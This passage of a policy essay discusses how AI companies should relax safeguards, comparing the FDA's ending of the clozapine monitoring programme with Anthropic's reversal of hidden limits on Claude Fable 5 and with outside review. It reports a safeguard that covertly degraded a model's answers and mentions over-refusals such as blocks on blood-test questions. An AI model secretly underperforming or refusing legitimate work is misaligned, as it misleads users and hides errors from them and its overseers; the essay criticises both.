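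OpenAI's examples of reasons to update the report are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. OpenAI doesn't mention loosening a safeguard, but removing a classifier could undermine a justification that relied on it. OpenAI also records reasonably foreseeable conditions under which a justification would fail. If one of those conditions were the catch rate falling below 95%, a relaxation that caused this would be a clear reason to update the report.

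If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, the code requires it to finish the update before the change reaches the market. It is less clear whether this rule covers a change to a separate classifier when the model itself stays the same. Regulators could settle this by treating the model and its safeguards as one system. The public might still learn little, because the full report goes to the AI Office.

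### How the US drug regulator ended a safety programme

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal test for ending a safeguard. When a drug's label isn't enough to control a serious risk, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. A REMS must be necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can remove requirements that no longer meet this test, and can also change or remove them to reduce the burden on health care. The law therefore doesn't set a higher bar for removing a requirement than for imposing one.

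The FDA applied this test to clozapine, an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs haven't helped. In rare cases, clozapine causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In 1975, eight patients in Finland died after taking it. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required regular blood tests and allowed pharmacies to supply clozapine only to patients whose results were acceptable.

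The danger was real but manageable. Alvir and colleagues, in *Clozapine-Induced Agranulocytosis* (1993), studied 11,555 US patients who had these tests. Seventy-three developed the most severe form of the condition, mostly in the first three months, and two died, about 1 in every 5,800 patients studied.

The safeguard also did harm, because missing paperwork could interrupt treatment and stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back. Doctors and patients told the FDA that the programme discouraged people from using a drug that also reduces suicidal behaviour. When a new version of the programme caused widespread problems in November 2021, the FDA stopped enforcing the requirement that pharmacies obtain an authorisation before dispensing. It therefore had about three years of experience with looser rules before deciding whether to end the programme.

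In November 2024, an advisory panel voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and it formally ended the programme in June. It acknowledged that the risk of severe neutropenia remained, and the drug kept its prominent warning. The FDA still recommended blood tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months and monthly after that, but pharmacies no longer had to see the results.

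AI companies could copy much of this process. The FDA considered both the harm the safeguard caused and the harm it prevented, and it asked outside experts to vote in public. It removed the barrier without waiting for the danger to disappear, but kept the monitoring.

The comparison with drug regulation fails mainly because attackers adapt to the rules, while side effects don't. Clozapine is no more likely to harm a patient's white blood cells because the FDA has relaxed a requirement, so decades of records are a good guide to what will happen next. A low rate of AI misuse under a block is a much poorer guide to the rate after the block is removed.

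The patient who benefits from clozapine is also the one it endangers, and a doctor can often catch the problem in time. Someone who misuses an AI model usually harms other people. The comparison is therefore weakest for biological weapons and strongest for self-harm, where the user is usually the person at risk. It is also limited because a drug stays the same for decades, while a company may replace its model within months.

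### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic reversed one of its decisions in about a day, whereas the FDA took years over clozapine. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had a safeguard against requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. The model still answered these requests, but the safeguard was designed to make its answers worse without the user's knowledge. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

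Critics began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

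By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company kept the limits in place and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

This relaxed the safeguard only slightly. A user who knows a safeguard has intervened can rephrase the request or go to another company, but a user who gets a quietly weakened answer may not think to do so. Anthropic had defended the limits as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. It cited no new evidence about that risk when it reversed the decision.

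It didn't need any, because the strongest objection was that users can't trust a tool that secretly gives worse answers. The secrecy also made over-refusal harder to measure. The safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, and legitimate users in that group would have had no reason to report a block they couldn't see.

A day would have been too short to decide whether to remove the limits altogether. The strength of a backlash may show how much users dislike a safeguard, but not how much harm it prevents. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, so it had a financial reason to end the bad publicity. A company under such pressure can immediately correct how it treats users, but it should change what it allows only on evidence it would have accepted before the backlash.

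Clear default rules can help staff resist pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company responded to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and examined each type of work before allowing it to resume. It now expects staff who receive one of the most serious monitoring alerts to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules apply to internal research, but a company could use a similar default for decisions about relaxing safeguards, keeping the old safeguard whenever staff can't resolve a dispute about the evidence.

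### Outside review

Anthropic has fairly strict standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income and reputation can't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Relaxing a safeguard would rarely trigger such a review, though. Anthropic requires one only when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but that review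 doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were right.

OpenAI has more discretion. It works with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants this and good testing is available, and its Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as it developed its new approach. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the next month, says the company is working on a framework for structured safety documentation, but this framework concerns training runs, not changes to safeguards on released models.

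The main argument for outside review is that companies benefit from relaxing safeguards and currently judge their own evidence. A reviewer could examine results that a company doesn't want to publish, such as the miss rate, which Anthropic left out of its August biology announcement. Outsiders may also notice mistakes that staff overlook, as happened with the stolen access key. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

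Review can also make it easier to relax a safeguard. A company that narrows a biology block on its own will face suspicion even if its evidence is good. It can defend the decision more easily if independent specialists have examined the evidence and agree, as the advisory panel did with clozapine.

The most obvious drawback of reviewing each relaxation is delay. If a review took 30 days, patients and programmers would spend that time putting up with errors that the company already knew how to fix. If the company could tighten a safeguard in an afternoon, restrictions would also build up faster than it could remove them. The company might also launch with weaker safeguards to avoid having to ask permission later.

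Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review. In biology, giving outsiders realistic harmful requests and working jailbreaks increases the number of people who could leak them. Reviewers may also be too strict if they expect more blame for approving a change that leads to disaster than for delaying useful work, or too lenient if they hope for more business from the company.

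Outside review is easiest to justify for safeguards against biological weapons. A company should get one before relaxing any of these safeguards in a way that could let more dangerous requests through. It could fix obvious errors, such as blocks on questions about blood tests, without waiting for a review if its own tests showed no loss of protection against weapons. In cybersecurity, it could seek a review before allowing a new class of work, such as writing exploits, but retune its classifiers without one. For most image and fiction rules, publishing the reasons and later results should be enough, except where a change affects children or real people.

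Reviewers could limit themselves to running a non-inferiority test on their own secret set of harmful requests and publishing only whether the new classifier passed. This would take less time than reviewing a whole risk report and wouldn't require them to publish dangerous details. The company could keep the final decision, as the FDA does when it consults an advisory panel, but if it went ahead when the reviewers disagreed, it should have to explain why publicly.
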